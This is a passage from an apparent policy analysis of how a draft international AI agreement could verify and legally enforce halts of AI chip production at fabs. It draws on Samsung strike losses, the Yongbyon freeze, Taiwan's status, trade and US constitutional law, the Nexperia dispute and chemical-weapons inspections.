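The newspaper also gives an industry estimate that scales this loss up to 2.6 trillion won a day. That figure exaggerates the cost of a long stoppage, because most of the damage happens when the machines stop with wafers inside them. The wafer losses at Austin, spread over 43 days, come to less than 10 billion won a day, although the two sites made different products. Thubron reports in *Samsung avoids worst-case strike scenario as court restricts union action* that South Korea's prime minister, Kim Min-seok, made a similar distinction before the 2026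 strike. Kim put the direct loss at up to 1 trillion won for each day of halted production, but the total economic damage at up to 100 trillion if the wafers in process were ruined. He was trying to prevent the strike, so both figures are probably high.

The number of ruined wafers would matter even more to inspectors than the cost. The 71,000 wafers at Austin would fill 2,840 carriers. If a fab making AI chips stopped in the same way, its operator could take one carrier of good wafers and record it as damaged. That carrier would yield enough chips to complete a prohibited training run in under two weeks. An orderly wind-down with inspectors inside would cost the owner less and leave far fewer damaged wafers to check.

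Recovery also adds weeks to a stoppage. Kim Dong-won of KB Securities estimated that Samsung would need two to three weeks to restart its lines after an 18-day strike, and Tom's Hardware put the whole period of reduced output, including the wind-down, at six weeks or longer. The technical body should therefore avoid using brief halts to warn careless plants. Holding finished dies in a sealed store would put pressure on the owner without the plant losing several weeks of production.

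### How to tell that a fab is idle

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis, grades the technology for each part of a halt. It rates the verified shutdown of a fab "high", meaning that no technological obstacle remains. It rates fab inspections and controls on equipment and materials "medium", meaning that they would take significant effort to put into practice. The paper calls these grades preliminary, and they measure only the technology, not whether a government would agree.

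The difference between the two grades makes sense for a plant that closes completely. Without the owner's permission, other governments can photograph the plant from space and, if grid data are available, monitor its electricity use. An inspection needs access, trained staff and rules on trade secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and stock audits as parts of an inspection.

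But an owner who hopes to reopen will keep the plant's support systems running. Air handling, cooling and water treatment use around half of a typical fab's electricity, and most of that use continues while the machines are on standby. A 100-megawatt fab might still draw 50 megawatts or more without finishing any wafers. Nearly all of this energy leaves the building as heat, so the plant would still look warm in a thermal image. If 7,000 people came to work to maintain it, as at Samsung, there would also be cars in the car parks.

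A small violation would also be hard to detect from the plant's electricity use. A fab that draws 100 megawatts uses 73,000 megawatt-hours a month. If it processes 100,000 wafers in that time, each wafer takes 0.73 megawatt-hours, so a carrier of 25 would need about 18 megawatt-hours. Over the three months needed to make them, this averages 8 kilowatts. The real figure would be higher because machines run inefficiently with so few wafers, but it would still be hard to notice in a plant that uses 50 megawatts on standby.

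Deliveries are more informative. An idle fab has no use for large quantities of blank wafers or light-sensitive film, and the film lasts only about six months to a year. A plant that keeps ordering film is probably printing wafers. The table compares the evidence for a plant that has closed completely, one on standby and one that has stopped only its AI wafer production.

| Evidence | Plant closed and cold | Plant on standby | Only AI wafers stopped |
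|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and heat | Close to zero | Still high, perhaps half the usual level | Almost unchanged |
| Satellite images | Show an empty site | Show a staffed site | Show a normal site |
| Deliveries of wafers and chemicals | None | Very few | Slightly fewer |
| Lithography logs | No exposures | Test exposures only | Show which masks the fab used |
| Seals | On machines and stores | On machines and stores | On AI masks and stores |
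| Resident inspectors | Occasional visits may be enough | Needed to check maintenance | Essential |

The high rating applies only to the first of these situations. A fab that replaced its AI wafers with phone wafers would look the same from outside, so confirming a partial halt is a form of fab inspection and deserves at most a medium rating. For example, more than 40,000 workers reportedly joined an earlier one-day strike at Samsung, and night-shift output at the foundry fell sharply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung narrowly avoids 18-day chip strike after last-minute wage deal*. The plants stayed open, so satellite images would probably have shown little of this.

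*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also claims that rival states could independently verify a production moratorium "with ease". This is plausible if every advanced fab closes and cools down. If the fabs keep making phone processors, or are kept on standby until the moratorium ends, rivals would need inspectors inside them.

When owners have to switch off installed AI chips, Article VII of the draft agreement requires inspectors or approved devices to verify continuously that the chips stay off. Article VI has no such requirement for a halted plant. Article VII's wording would also work in Article VI, and without it a government might argue that the duty to accept inspectors ended when production stopped.

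### Pressure on an unwilling operator

If an operator ignores the order to stop, foreign suppliers could make it hard to continue. Advanced fabs depend on spare parts, software, chemicals and visiting engineers from several countries. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invader could not run the company's fabs by force, because they need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

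Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could disable its EUV machines remotely. According to people familiar with the matter, the company had assured Dutch officials of this when they asked what would happen if China invaded Taiwan. The report does not establish how the shutdown works or whether an operator could prevent it by disconnecting the machines. The method would not work against SMIC, which has no EUV machines. Governments could not test it on a working fab without doing the damage they wanted to threaten, so they would have to rely on ASML's word.

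Withdrawing service is slower but better tested. When the United States restricted support for advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, the American equipment makers Lam Research and KLA withdrew staff from YMTC. YMTC kept making flash memory, and SMIC made the 7-nanometre processor for a phone that Huawei released in August 2023. Both companies had engineers who could maintain much of the equipment, and some parts were available elsewhere. The restrictions made expansion harder but did not stop production at existing fabs.

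Restricting the supply of materials has also worked slowly. In July 2019, Japan tightened its controls on exports of three materials to South Korea, including the light-sensitive film for EUV lithography. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their fabs running with existing stocks and other sources. Japan still approved some shipments, so a complete ban might have had more effect. Even under a ban, a fab with several months of supplies could finish all the wafers inside it before it ran out.

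Every product in a fab depends on chemicals and lithography service, so cutting them off would stop phone processors as well. Withholding HBM would mainly affect AI chips, which makes it the better choice where a plant depends on foreign memory. All of these methods weaken with use because they give the target a reason to develop its own suppliers, as China has been doing since the export controls began. They would be most useful in the first months of a dispute, while governments tried to get inspectors back into the plant.

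### The Yongbyon freeze

The closest precedent for a monitored halt is the freeze at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear centre. Under the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States in October 1994, North Korea froze a small working reactor, a plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel and a fuel factory, and stopped building two larger reactors, one of them at another site. In return, it was to receive two modern power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.

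IAEA inspectors lived near the site, sealed equipment and installed cameras. American specialists helped pack about 8,000 spent fuel rods from the reactor into steel canisters, which the agency also sealed. The freeze on plutonium production held for eight years. The inspectors had only a few large facilities to watch, and satellites could see steam from the cooling tower whenever the reactor was running, which is a clearer signal than a fab on standby gives.

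The freeze did not stop North Korea from pursuing a second route to a bomb, uranium enrichment. During the 1990s the country began to acquire enrichment equipment with help from Pakistan. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about this work, and in November the United States and its partners suspended the oil deliveries. The promised reactors were already years behind schedule.

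The monitoring then collapsed within weeks. North Korea announced on 12 December that it would restart the plants, began removing seals and disabling cameras about ten days later, and expelled the last inspectors on 31 December. By the end of February the small reactor was running again. In October 2003 North Korea said it had reprocessed the 8,000 rods. They contained roughly 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for several bombs, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

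The seals made the violation obvious but could not prevent it. The fuel rods did the most damage because they were already at the plant and needed only one more stage of processing. Half-made wafers would pose a similar risk. A fab that had to start with blank wafers would need a few weeks to restart and three months to produce its first dies, while a fab with nearly finished wafers in store could have dies within days of breaking the seals. Inspectors should therefore destroy the lots closest to completion or store them outside the host country. The Agreed Framework provided for sending the fuel rods abroad, but only at a later stage, which the two countries never reached.

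Yongbyon also shows that a halt is less likely to last once the government stops getting anything in return. A closed plant still costs its owner money and makes no chips, so the host government needs a continuing benefit, such as access to tracked chips made elsewhere. If another government can withdraw that benefit on its own, the halt may end over an unrelated dispute.

### Reopening a plant or closing it for good

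The safest way to reopen a plant would be to install the tracking while the plant is still idle, count everything inside, compare the count with that from the first day of the halt, and only then remove the seals. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA advises builders of nuclear plants on designs that are easy to inspect. A halted fab would have time to make similar changes, such as fitting scanners to its storage racks or separating the exits for scrap and finished wafers.

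Inspectors should watch the restart closely, because an operator could hide good wafers among the losses it produces. Engineers run many test wafers to bring the machines back within their limits, and more dies than usual fail in the first weeks. Production should begin with a few lots that inspectors can follow from start to finish, and inspectors should count every test wafer. It is hard to predict how long a restart would take after a halt of a year or more, because the known halts lasted weeks and the plant's engineers might have found other jobs.

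Some owners would rather stop making AI chips permanently. Under the draft, the technical body oversees the closing or conversion of a plant and can then end the monitoring. Companies close and convert fabs for commercial reasons, usually with plenty of warning. Samsung plans to shut its last foundry lines for 8-inch wafers, an older and smaller size, by the end of 2030, according to *Samsung to exit 8-inch foundry business by 2030, report says* (Wang, 2026). South Korean chip designers will have to find other manufacturers, which have little spare capacity. In 2018, GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7-nanometre process but kept its New York fab running on older ones.

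After a conversion like the one in New York, the technical body would find it hard to decide when to stop monitoring the plant. A fab that gives up its newest process may keep machines that can still make AI processors, as SMIC has shown with older equipment, and Article VI covers any plant that is "potentially producing" AI chips. Dismantling a prominent piece of equipment does little to prove that a plant will stay shut. North Korea blew up the Yongbyon cooling tower in front of television cameras in 2008, and by 2013 the reactor was running again with a different cooling system. Monitoring should end only when the plant no longer has the lithography machines for AI chips, and occasional visits would be sensible for a few years after that.

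When a plant closes, its machines also have to be sold or destroyed. A large fab contains hundreds of them, and the Executive Council would have to approve each transfer of equipment for making AI chips. The plant would therefore need a complete list of its machines, with a buyer or a destruction certificate for each. Without that list, machines from a plant that inspectors had closed could end up in a plant they did not know about.

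## Legal authority to inspect and to halt

Inspectors need legal authority to enter a plant, and a government needs it to close one. A halt under an international agreement requires the consent of the country where the plant is located and a domestic law that binds the plant's owner. Scher and colleagues leave most of these questions to legal experts, and the earlier version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disclaims expertise in international law.

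### Consent and the case of Taiwan

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Under Article 35, an outside state can take on an obligation only by expressly accepting it in writing. The United States never ratified the convention but treats most of it as customary law.

Members would also give up some control over the terms they had consented to. Under Article XIV of the draft, amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees on them. South Korea could join under one set of rules, and a year later the United States and China could agree on stricter ones. The Vienna Convention permits this if the treaty provides for it, but a parliament might hesitate to ratify such a treaty.

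Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI processors, is the hardest case. Its government, the Republic of China, ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 1970. It lost China's UN seat to Beijing in October 1971, and in December the IAEA also recognised Beijing as China's only government. That month the IAEA, Taiwan and the United States signed an agreement under which inspections in Taiwan continued. When the United States broke off formal relations with Taiwan in 1979, Congress kept existing agreements in force through the Taiwan Relations Act. The IAEA calls the territory "Taiwan, China" in its documents, which lets Beijing tolerate the inspections.

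The arrangement succeeded largely because Taiwan depended on the United States for reactors, fuel and military protection. Taiwan worked on nuclear weapons in the 1970s and again in the 1980s, while IAEA inspectors were visiting its reactors. American pressure ended both efforts, the second in 1988 after Chang Hsien-yi, deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, defected.

The United States has similar leverage over TSMC, which needs American machines, design software and customers. But chips matter far more to Taiwan than nuclear power, which it gave up when its last reactor closed in May 2025. Many Taiwanese also think the world's need for their chips helps deter an invasion.

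Taipei would probably object more to who receives the inspection results than to the inspections themselves. Article X of the draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so Beijing would get the production records of TSMC's fabs. In the website version, the agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation. Taiwan would find a similar rule for fabs much easier to accept.

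Beijing has accepted Taiwan's participation in international bodies under other names. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a separate customs territory. It also takes part, as a "fishing entity" that agreed in writing to follow the rules, in the commission that manages tuna fishing in the western Pacific. The problem of Taiwan's name can therefore be solved, but the Chinese veto over approvals for Taiwanese plants is a bigger problem.

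A workable version might be an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the technical body, under which China would send no inspectors and receive no plant records. China would have to trust the technical body's count, but it would benefit too, because without an agreement the largest source of AI chips, most of which go to American companies, would stay untracked.

### Countries that stay outside

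The draft's export limits, which include a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-parties, would put countries that stay out at a disadvantage. Scher and colleagues intend this partly as an inducement to join, since members could make and own AI chips without fear of a hostile response.

In a post on countries that refuse to join, the MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-parties, giving members access to shared computing clusters, and helping poorer members with the cost of monitoring. The team argues that outsiders' existing chips would wear out and become obsolete, and that no outside country could build state-of-the-art AI hardware if China, the United States and their close allies all joined.

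That argument works for most countries but not for the few that make the chips or the machines used to produce them. If Taiwan or the Netherlands stayed out, a trade ban would hurt the coalition at least as much as the outsider. A country that did not join would also have no duty to halt its own fabs.

The sabotage and strikes that Article XII allows as a last resort could also be used against states outside the treaty. Members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but non-parties have not. The UN Charter, which overrides other treaties, bans the use of force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, but making untracked chips falls far short of an armed attack.

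The UN Security Council could lawfully bind states outside the coalition. In 2004, it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to control materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI chips would need votes from nine of the Council's 15 members and no veto from Russia, France, Britain or the coalition's two leaders, the United States and China.

### Trade law

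A ban on selling chips to non-parties conflicts with Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which prohibits bans and most other limits on exports between WTO members. A production halt is less of a problem because Article XI concerns trade, and a halt also bars the plant from making AI chips for domestic customers.

A GATT panel has already ruled against one chip agreement under this rule. In 1986 Japan promised the United States that it would monitor the prices of the chips it exported to other countries. The European Community complained, and in 1988 the panel found that the monitoring restricted exports, even though Japan had imposed no formal ban. The panel also objected to export licences that took up to three months to issue. An agreement between the United States and China that limited sales to everyone else would be open to the same complaint.

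The coalition would defend itself with Article XXI, which lets a government take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests on certain grounds, including an "emergency in international relations". A panel first interpreted this article in 2019, in a case Ukraine brought against Russia over transit routes. The panel rejected Russia's claim to be the sole judge of whether the exception applied, and decided for itself whether there was an emergency, which it understood as armed conflict, a serious crisis or something comparable. It then let Russia define its own security interests in good faith and required only a plausible link between those interests and the restrictions. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine qualified as an emergency and the restrictions met this test.

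The United States lost on the same point in December 2022. It had justified tariffs on steel and aluminium partly by citing global overcapacity, and the panels found that this was not a serious enough emergency. It rejected the rulings and blocked them by appealing to the WTO's idle Appellate Body.

A ban on AI chips would fall between these cases. The panels looked for a crisis between states, and a dangerous technology that several countries are developing does not obviously count as one. A race in which governments threatened each other over superintelligence probably would. The draft's restriction on ordinary 28-nanometre chips is harder to defend, because chips of this kind, such as those used in cars, have only a weak link to superintelligence.

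Two other routes are safer. Article XXI also exempts action that a government takes to meet its obligations under the UN Charter, so it would cover a chip ban required by a binding Security Council resolution. WTO members can also grant a waiver, as they did in 2003 for countries that ban trade in rough diamonds with states outside the Kimberley Process, the scheme against diamonds that finance wars. But members normally grant waivers by consensus, and a country facing a chip ban could object.

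### Foreign owners of a closed plant

Many investment treaties let a foreign company take a government to arbitration for expropriating the company's property, either directly or through rules that make it worthless. The company usually has to show more than a large loss. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company sought compensation after California banned a petrol additive made from its product. The tribunal rejected the claim, reasoning that a non-discriminatory rule for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to adopt such a rule.

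In *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), unlike in *Methanex*, the investor won. Mexico had refused to renew the permit of a Spanish-owned landfill, mainly because of local opposition. The tribunal found that the site posed no serious danger to health or the environment and awarded the owner about $5.5 million. If a fab stayed closed because inspectors could not count its wafers, the owner's claim would resemble *Methanex*. It would look much more like *Tecmed* if inspectors had approved the tracking and a rival government had vetoed the approval without giving a reason.

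Whether an owner can bring a claim depends on the two countries involved. Samsung could bring one under the trade agreement between South Korea and the United States if Washington closed its Texas fabs. But a footnote in that agreement obliges the tribunal to accept the security exception whenever a government invokes it, so the claim would probably fail. The United States has no investment treaty with Taiwan, so TSMC would have to challenge a closure of its Arizona plants in American courts.

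### Inspecting a plant in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court ruled for the owner, but it also made inspection warrants easy to get. The government does not need evidence of a violation if it can show that it chose the business under a general inspection plan with neutral criteria.

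The US Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Chip manufacturing is not among them, so Congress should assume that inspectors need a warrant or the owner's consent.

The 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States offers a model. Officials first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, a judge can issue an administrative warrant of the kind described in *Barlow's*. For a challenge inspection of a suspected site, officials need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe someone has broken the law.

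This procedure could clash with the draft, which requires access to a suspected site within 24 hours. If a judge found the evidence too weak, the United States would have to break either the agreement or its own constitution. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids the problem by letting a country take account of its constitutional rules on searches, but Article X of the draft has no such provision. The 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If China adopted the same exception for SMIC's fabs, it could keep inspectors out whenever it liked.

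A warrant is better suited to a visit than to stationing inspectors at a plant permanently. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Those plants' federal licences require them to accept the inspectors, and a licence to make AI chips could include the same condition.

Export law could also obstruct inspections. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even inside the United States. Showing process data to a Chinese inspector in an Arizona fab could therefore put the plant's owner in breach of export controls, unless Congress or the Commerce Department made an exception.

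### Ordering a halt in the United States

The president could not close a fab just by citing the agreement. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court struck down the order because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, which later courts have relied on, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress opposes it.

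Even a ratified treaty may need a statute to take effect in US law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot enforce a treaty that does not itself operate as domestic law until Congress passes a statute, and that the president alone cannot make such a treaty enforceable. The draft would almost certainly need a statute because it leaves so much to later annexes and decisions.

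In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that American courts could not enforce decisions that the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, made after the United States had ratified it. By the same reasoning, TSMC's subsidiary in Arizona could ignore the technical body's decisions. Congress would have to require an American agency to issue its own order when the technical body found that tracking had failed.

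### Who pays for a halted fab

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues mention this clause as a possible way to seize existing chips, but they do not discuss plants that lose production. For a plant, compensation depends on whether the government enters the property, takes control of it or only restricts its use.

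The leading case on entry is *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking, however short the visits, because it removed the owners' right to keep people out. But the Court exempted most government inspections for health and safety, including those an owner accepts in return for a permit. Inspections under a chip licence would probably be exempt if they were closely related to tracking.

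The legal authority to install permanent cameras is less certain. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court found that a cable television box on a New York apartment building was a taking because it permanently occupied the owner's property. The landlord eventually received one dollar in compensation, so even if a fab's owner won such a case, the government would pay very little for the space a few cameras occupy.

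A halt restricts what the owner may do with the plant, and courts judge most such restrictions under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). New York had stopped the owners of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower above the station. The Supreme Court considered the economic loss, the owners' reasonable expectations when they invested and the character of the government's action. It found no taking, partly because the owners could keep using the station as before.

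The owner of a mixed fab that could still make phone processors would have a weak claim under this test. The owner of an advanced packaging plant that served only AI customers would have a stronger one, especially if the plant opened before the agreement. A company that built a plant after Congress had passed the halt rule would struggle to argue that it had not expected a halt.

*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) concerned a temporary ban on almost all building on some land around Lake Tahoe, which a planning agency imposed for 32 months while it prepared a plan. The Court refused to treat the ban as an automatic taking and said that the *Penn Central* test should apply. It also warned that a moratorium of more than a year should be viewed with particular suspicion.

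A long halt costs a chip plant more than it costs a landowner, because machines lose value while they stand idle. TSMC writes off its equipment over five years, so on that schedule a one-year halt would use up 20 percent of a machine's life and a 32-month halt about 53 percent. The Supreme Court noted in 1993 that owners in earlier cases had received no compensation for losing about 75 percent and even 92.5 percent of their property's value. An owner who relied on lost value alone would therefore probably lose a claim for compensation, unless the halt lasted for most of the equipment's useful life.

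The closest precedent is a wartime order to stop production. In October 1942 the War Production Board closed American gold mines that it considered non-essential, so that miners would move to metals the military needed. The owners could do only the maintenance needed to keep the mines safe and in repair. The order lasted until 1945, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court refused the owners compensation. The Court noted that the government had not occupied or used the mines, and it gave great weight to the war. Courts might be less willing to deny compensation for a peacetime halt.

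The outcome was different when the government took possession of coal mines in 1943 to end a strike. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay for an owner's operating losses. An order telling a fab's owner to stop making AI chips looks like the gold-mine case. But if officials sealed the lithography machines or took parts of them abroad, the owner could argue that the government had taken possession.

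### Powers and secrecy laws elsewhere

Other chipmaking countries have laws that cover parts of the problem, though these laws mostly serve other purposes. All four countries in the table have laws that could make it risky for a company to show its records to foreign inspectors.

| Government | Powers it could build on | Laws that protect plant data |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Export licences for strategic high-technology goods | National Security Act: up to 12 years in prison for stealing core technologies for a foreign power, including chip processes at 14 nanometres or finer |
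| South Korea | Export licences; the constitution requires just compensation when the state restricts property for public need | Industrial technology law: companies need approval or must give notice before sending core technology abroad |
| Netherlands | A 1952 emergency law on the supply of goods; export licences for ASML's machines, within EU rules | Trade-secrets law based on an EU directive, which still allows disclosures to authorities that other laws require |
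| China | Broad administrative control over companies; export-control law | Data Security Law: companies need approval before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies; state-secrets law |

South Korea might have to compensate owners more readily than the United States, because its constitution mentions restrictions on property as well as expropriation. China could probably order a halt fastest, but it has the most freedom to declare a plant's records secret. The Dutch emergency law is the only one of these laws that a government has recently used against a chipmaker.

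### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018. In late September 2025 the Dutch economy ministry, fearing that technology and production would move to China, used the 1952 law to intervene. The order, which did not stop production, barred Nexperia for a year from making significant changes to its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026).

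A week or so later, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles corporate disputes, suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's shares under independent management. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, where the company packaged its chips. Honda had to stop making some cars, as The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports. China lifted the ban after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October, and the Dutch government suspended its own order in November.

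The company was still divided, as its Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan and the Chinese unit no longer followed instructions from headquarters. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation and kept its measures in place until the investigation ends, which could be as late as August 2029, according to IO+.

Both sides have since gone to court. Wingtech has prepared an arbitration case against the Dutch government over losses it puts at more than $8 billion, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*. Onno Hennis, a lawyer quoted there, thinks full compensation is unlikely because expropriation claims must meet a high standard and the government can argue that the court's measures caused the damage.

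In May 2026 Wingtech also sued in Dongguan for at least 8 billion yuan, or more than $1 billion. It sued under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets companies challenge discriminatory foreign measures in Chinese courts, according to Techzine's *Wingtech sues Nexperia for €1 billion*. The Dongguan court froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries, worth about €270 million. In November the court barred six respondents from selling or diluting shares in Nexperia or disposing of specified intellectual property, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*. Nexperia has sued Wingtech and Zhang in Amsterdam. Wingtech puts that claim at $2 billion, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

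On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that, by Wingtech's account, most of the obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. The court also let the officials who run Nexperia look for investors. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* reports that Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. Nexperia's ownership was still unsettled in mid-November 2026.

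Meanwhile, each half of Nexperia has been replacing what the other supplied. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026) reports that the head of the Chinese unit claimed in August that nearly all its chip production was now local, less than eleven months after the wafers stopped. The claim appeared in Chinese state media, and simple chips are far easier to replace than HBM or advanced processors. Still, it suggests that cutting off a plant's supplies may work only for a limited time.

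The Nexperia dispute suggests that a halt order may fail if only one government recognises it. Dutch judges could remove the company's chief executive but could not make its Dongguan plant follow instructions from headquarters. If the United States and China disagreed about a halt, a company with plants in both countries could face conflicting court orders.

### Clauses a workable text would need

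The halt rule in Article VI does not give any official the power to close a factory. Each member should have to pass a statute that makes it illegal to produce AI chips without a licence. The statute would name the national agency that inspects plants and orders halts, and it would override conflicting secrecy and export laws. Taiwan could pass the same statute and accept the obligations in writing.

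The text should also allow for warrants. An owner could insist on one, and a judge could refuse to issue it, but the licence would lapse if inspectors could not get in by a fixed date. The government would then follow its constitution without letting an uninspected plant make AI chips.

Article X requires the technical body to protect commercial secrets, but also to share all its information with the United States and China. For chip plants, the body should share only the wafer balance and its conclusion, with more detail only when wafers are missing. Article X also cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop a whistleblower from reporting a violation. National law would have to protect whistleblowers from prosecution too. Otherwise, a TSMC engineer who reported hidden wafers could still face charges under Taiwan's secrecy laws.

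A compensation clause could prevent years of litigation. Members could pay into a fund for owners who cooperated fully but had to stop production because nobody knew how to track their product, or because a rival government vetoed their approval. An owner who kept inspectors out would get nothing. The fund would also make a veto more expensive if the government that cast it had to pay.

Plant owners need a quick way to challenge a halt. US surface mining law lets an inspector stop work immediately when there is an imminent danger, and the owner can request temporary relief and get a decision within five days. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A chip statute could use the same deadline. It should also require the national agency to give technical reasons for each halt, because a judge can review those reasons but not a veto in the Executive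 Council.

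## How earlier controls on dual-use production worked

Article VI has no exact precedent, but governments have often restricted what factories may make, and in some cases they lost track of the output. Four cases are similar enough to be useful comparisons for chip plants: chemical factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Iranian workshops that made parts for uranium centrifuges, compact-disc plants in China, and producers of the gases that damage the ozone layer.

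### Chemical weapons plants and civilian chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since April 1997. A government that joins must declare every factory that has made chemical weapons since 1946, close it within 90 days, and later destroy it or convert it to peaceful use. Civilian plants that could make weapons or their ingredients stay open but must admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

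Fourteen states declared 97 weapons plants, a figure Scher and colleagues also give. By the end of 2017 the organisation had certified the destruction of 68 and conversion of 23, and the plants still awaiting destruction were in Iraq and Syria, according to OPCW (2018). A year later governments had destroyed 74 of the plants and converted the other 23, according to the United Nations. The convention's original deadline was 2007, but Iraq and Syria joined after that.

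NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, reports that seven of the converted plants remained under monitoring. Inspectors may enter a converted plant for ten years, after which the OPCW's Executive Council decides how much monitoring to continue.

The rules for civilian plants are more relevant to the halt rule, because AI chips would remain legal. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, a chemical used in inks and dyes that can be converted into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

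Plants that make none of the chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention can still be inspected if they produce more than 200 tonnes of other organic chemicals a year, because their equipment might be able to make more dangerous ones. The draft's phrase "potentially producing" would likewise cover chip plants based on what their equipment might be able to make. The convention keeps this wide coverage manageable by setting lighter requirements for less dangerous plants. An inspection of a Schedule 2 plant can last four days and needs 48 hours' notice, while an inspection of a Schedule 3 plant lasts at most one day and needs five days' notice.

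According to Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015), the OPCW carried out its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015, and more than 80 of the 191 member states had plants that inspectors could visit. In the years before the pandemic, it carried out 241 industry inspections a year. With nearly 5,000 sites open to inspection, that averaged about one visit per site every 20 years, although Schedule 2 plants were inspected more often.

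That inspection frequency is acceptable for chemicals because a militarily useful stock usually weighs tonnes. A fab would need inspectors present nearly all the time if a dangerous quantity of chips could leave in a single carrier of 25 wafers.

The convention's methods for protecting business secrets are easier to copy. During a visit, a company can cover sensitive displays, switch off computers and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter, as long as it offers another way to answer their questions. Inspectors can also analyse samples with an instrument that identifies chemicals by the masses of their fragments. This would normally reveal every ingredient of a company's product, but the OPCW can run the instrument's software in a restricted mode that shows only matches with a library of relevant chemicals.

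A fab could use a similar device to compare its masks with the register of AI chip designs. Inspectors would learn whether a mask matched a registered design without seeing the layouts of other chips, such as phone processors. Engineers would first have to develop the device, and it could identify only designs already in the register.

If a member suspects a secret site or a false declaration, it can request a challenge inspection. No member has ever done so, even though the voting rule makes a request hard to block. The requesting government has to make a public accusation and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The host also has time to prepare, because it can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

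This reluctance has been most striking in the case of Russia, which finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Six months later, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent, a type first developed in the Soviet Union, against the former spy Sergei Skripal in Britain. After the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, 45 countries sent Russia formal questions under the convention, but none requested a challenge inspection. Copying the convention's voting rule would therefore remove the draft's veto over inspections, but it would not ensure that countries requested them.

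While challenge inspectors wait for access to a site, they may search lorries leaving it, but not people or their private cars. That exemption makes little difference for a tonne of nerve agent, but an employee at a chip plant could carry 1,000 bare H100 dies past the inspectors in a bag.

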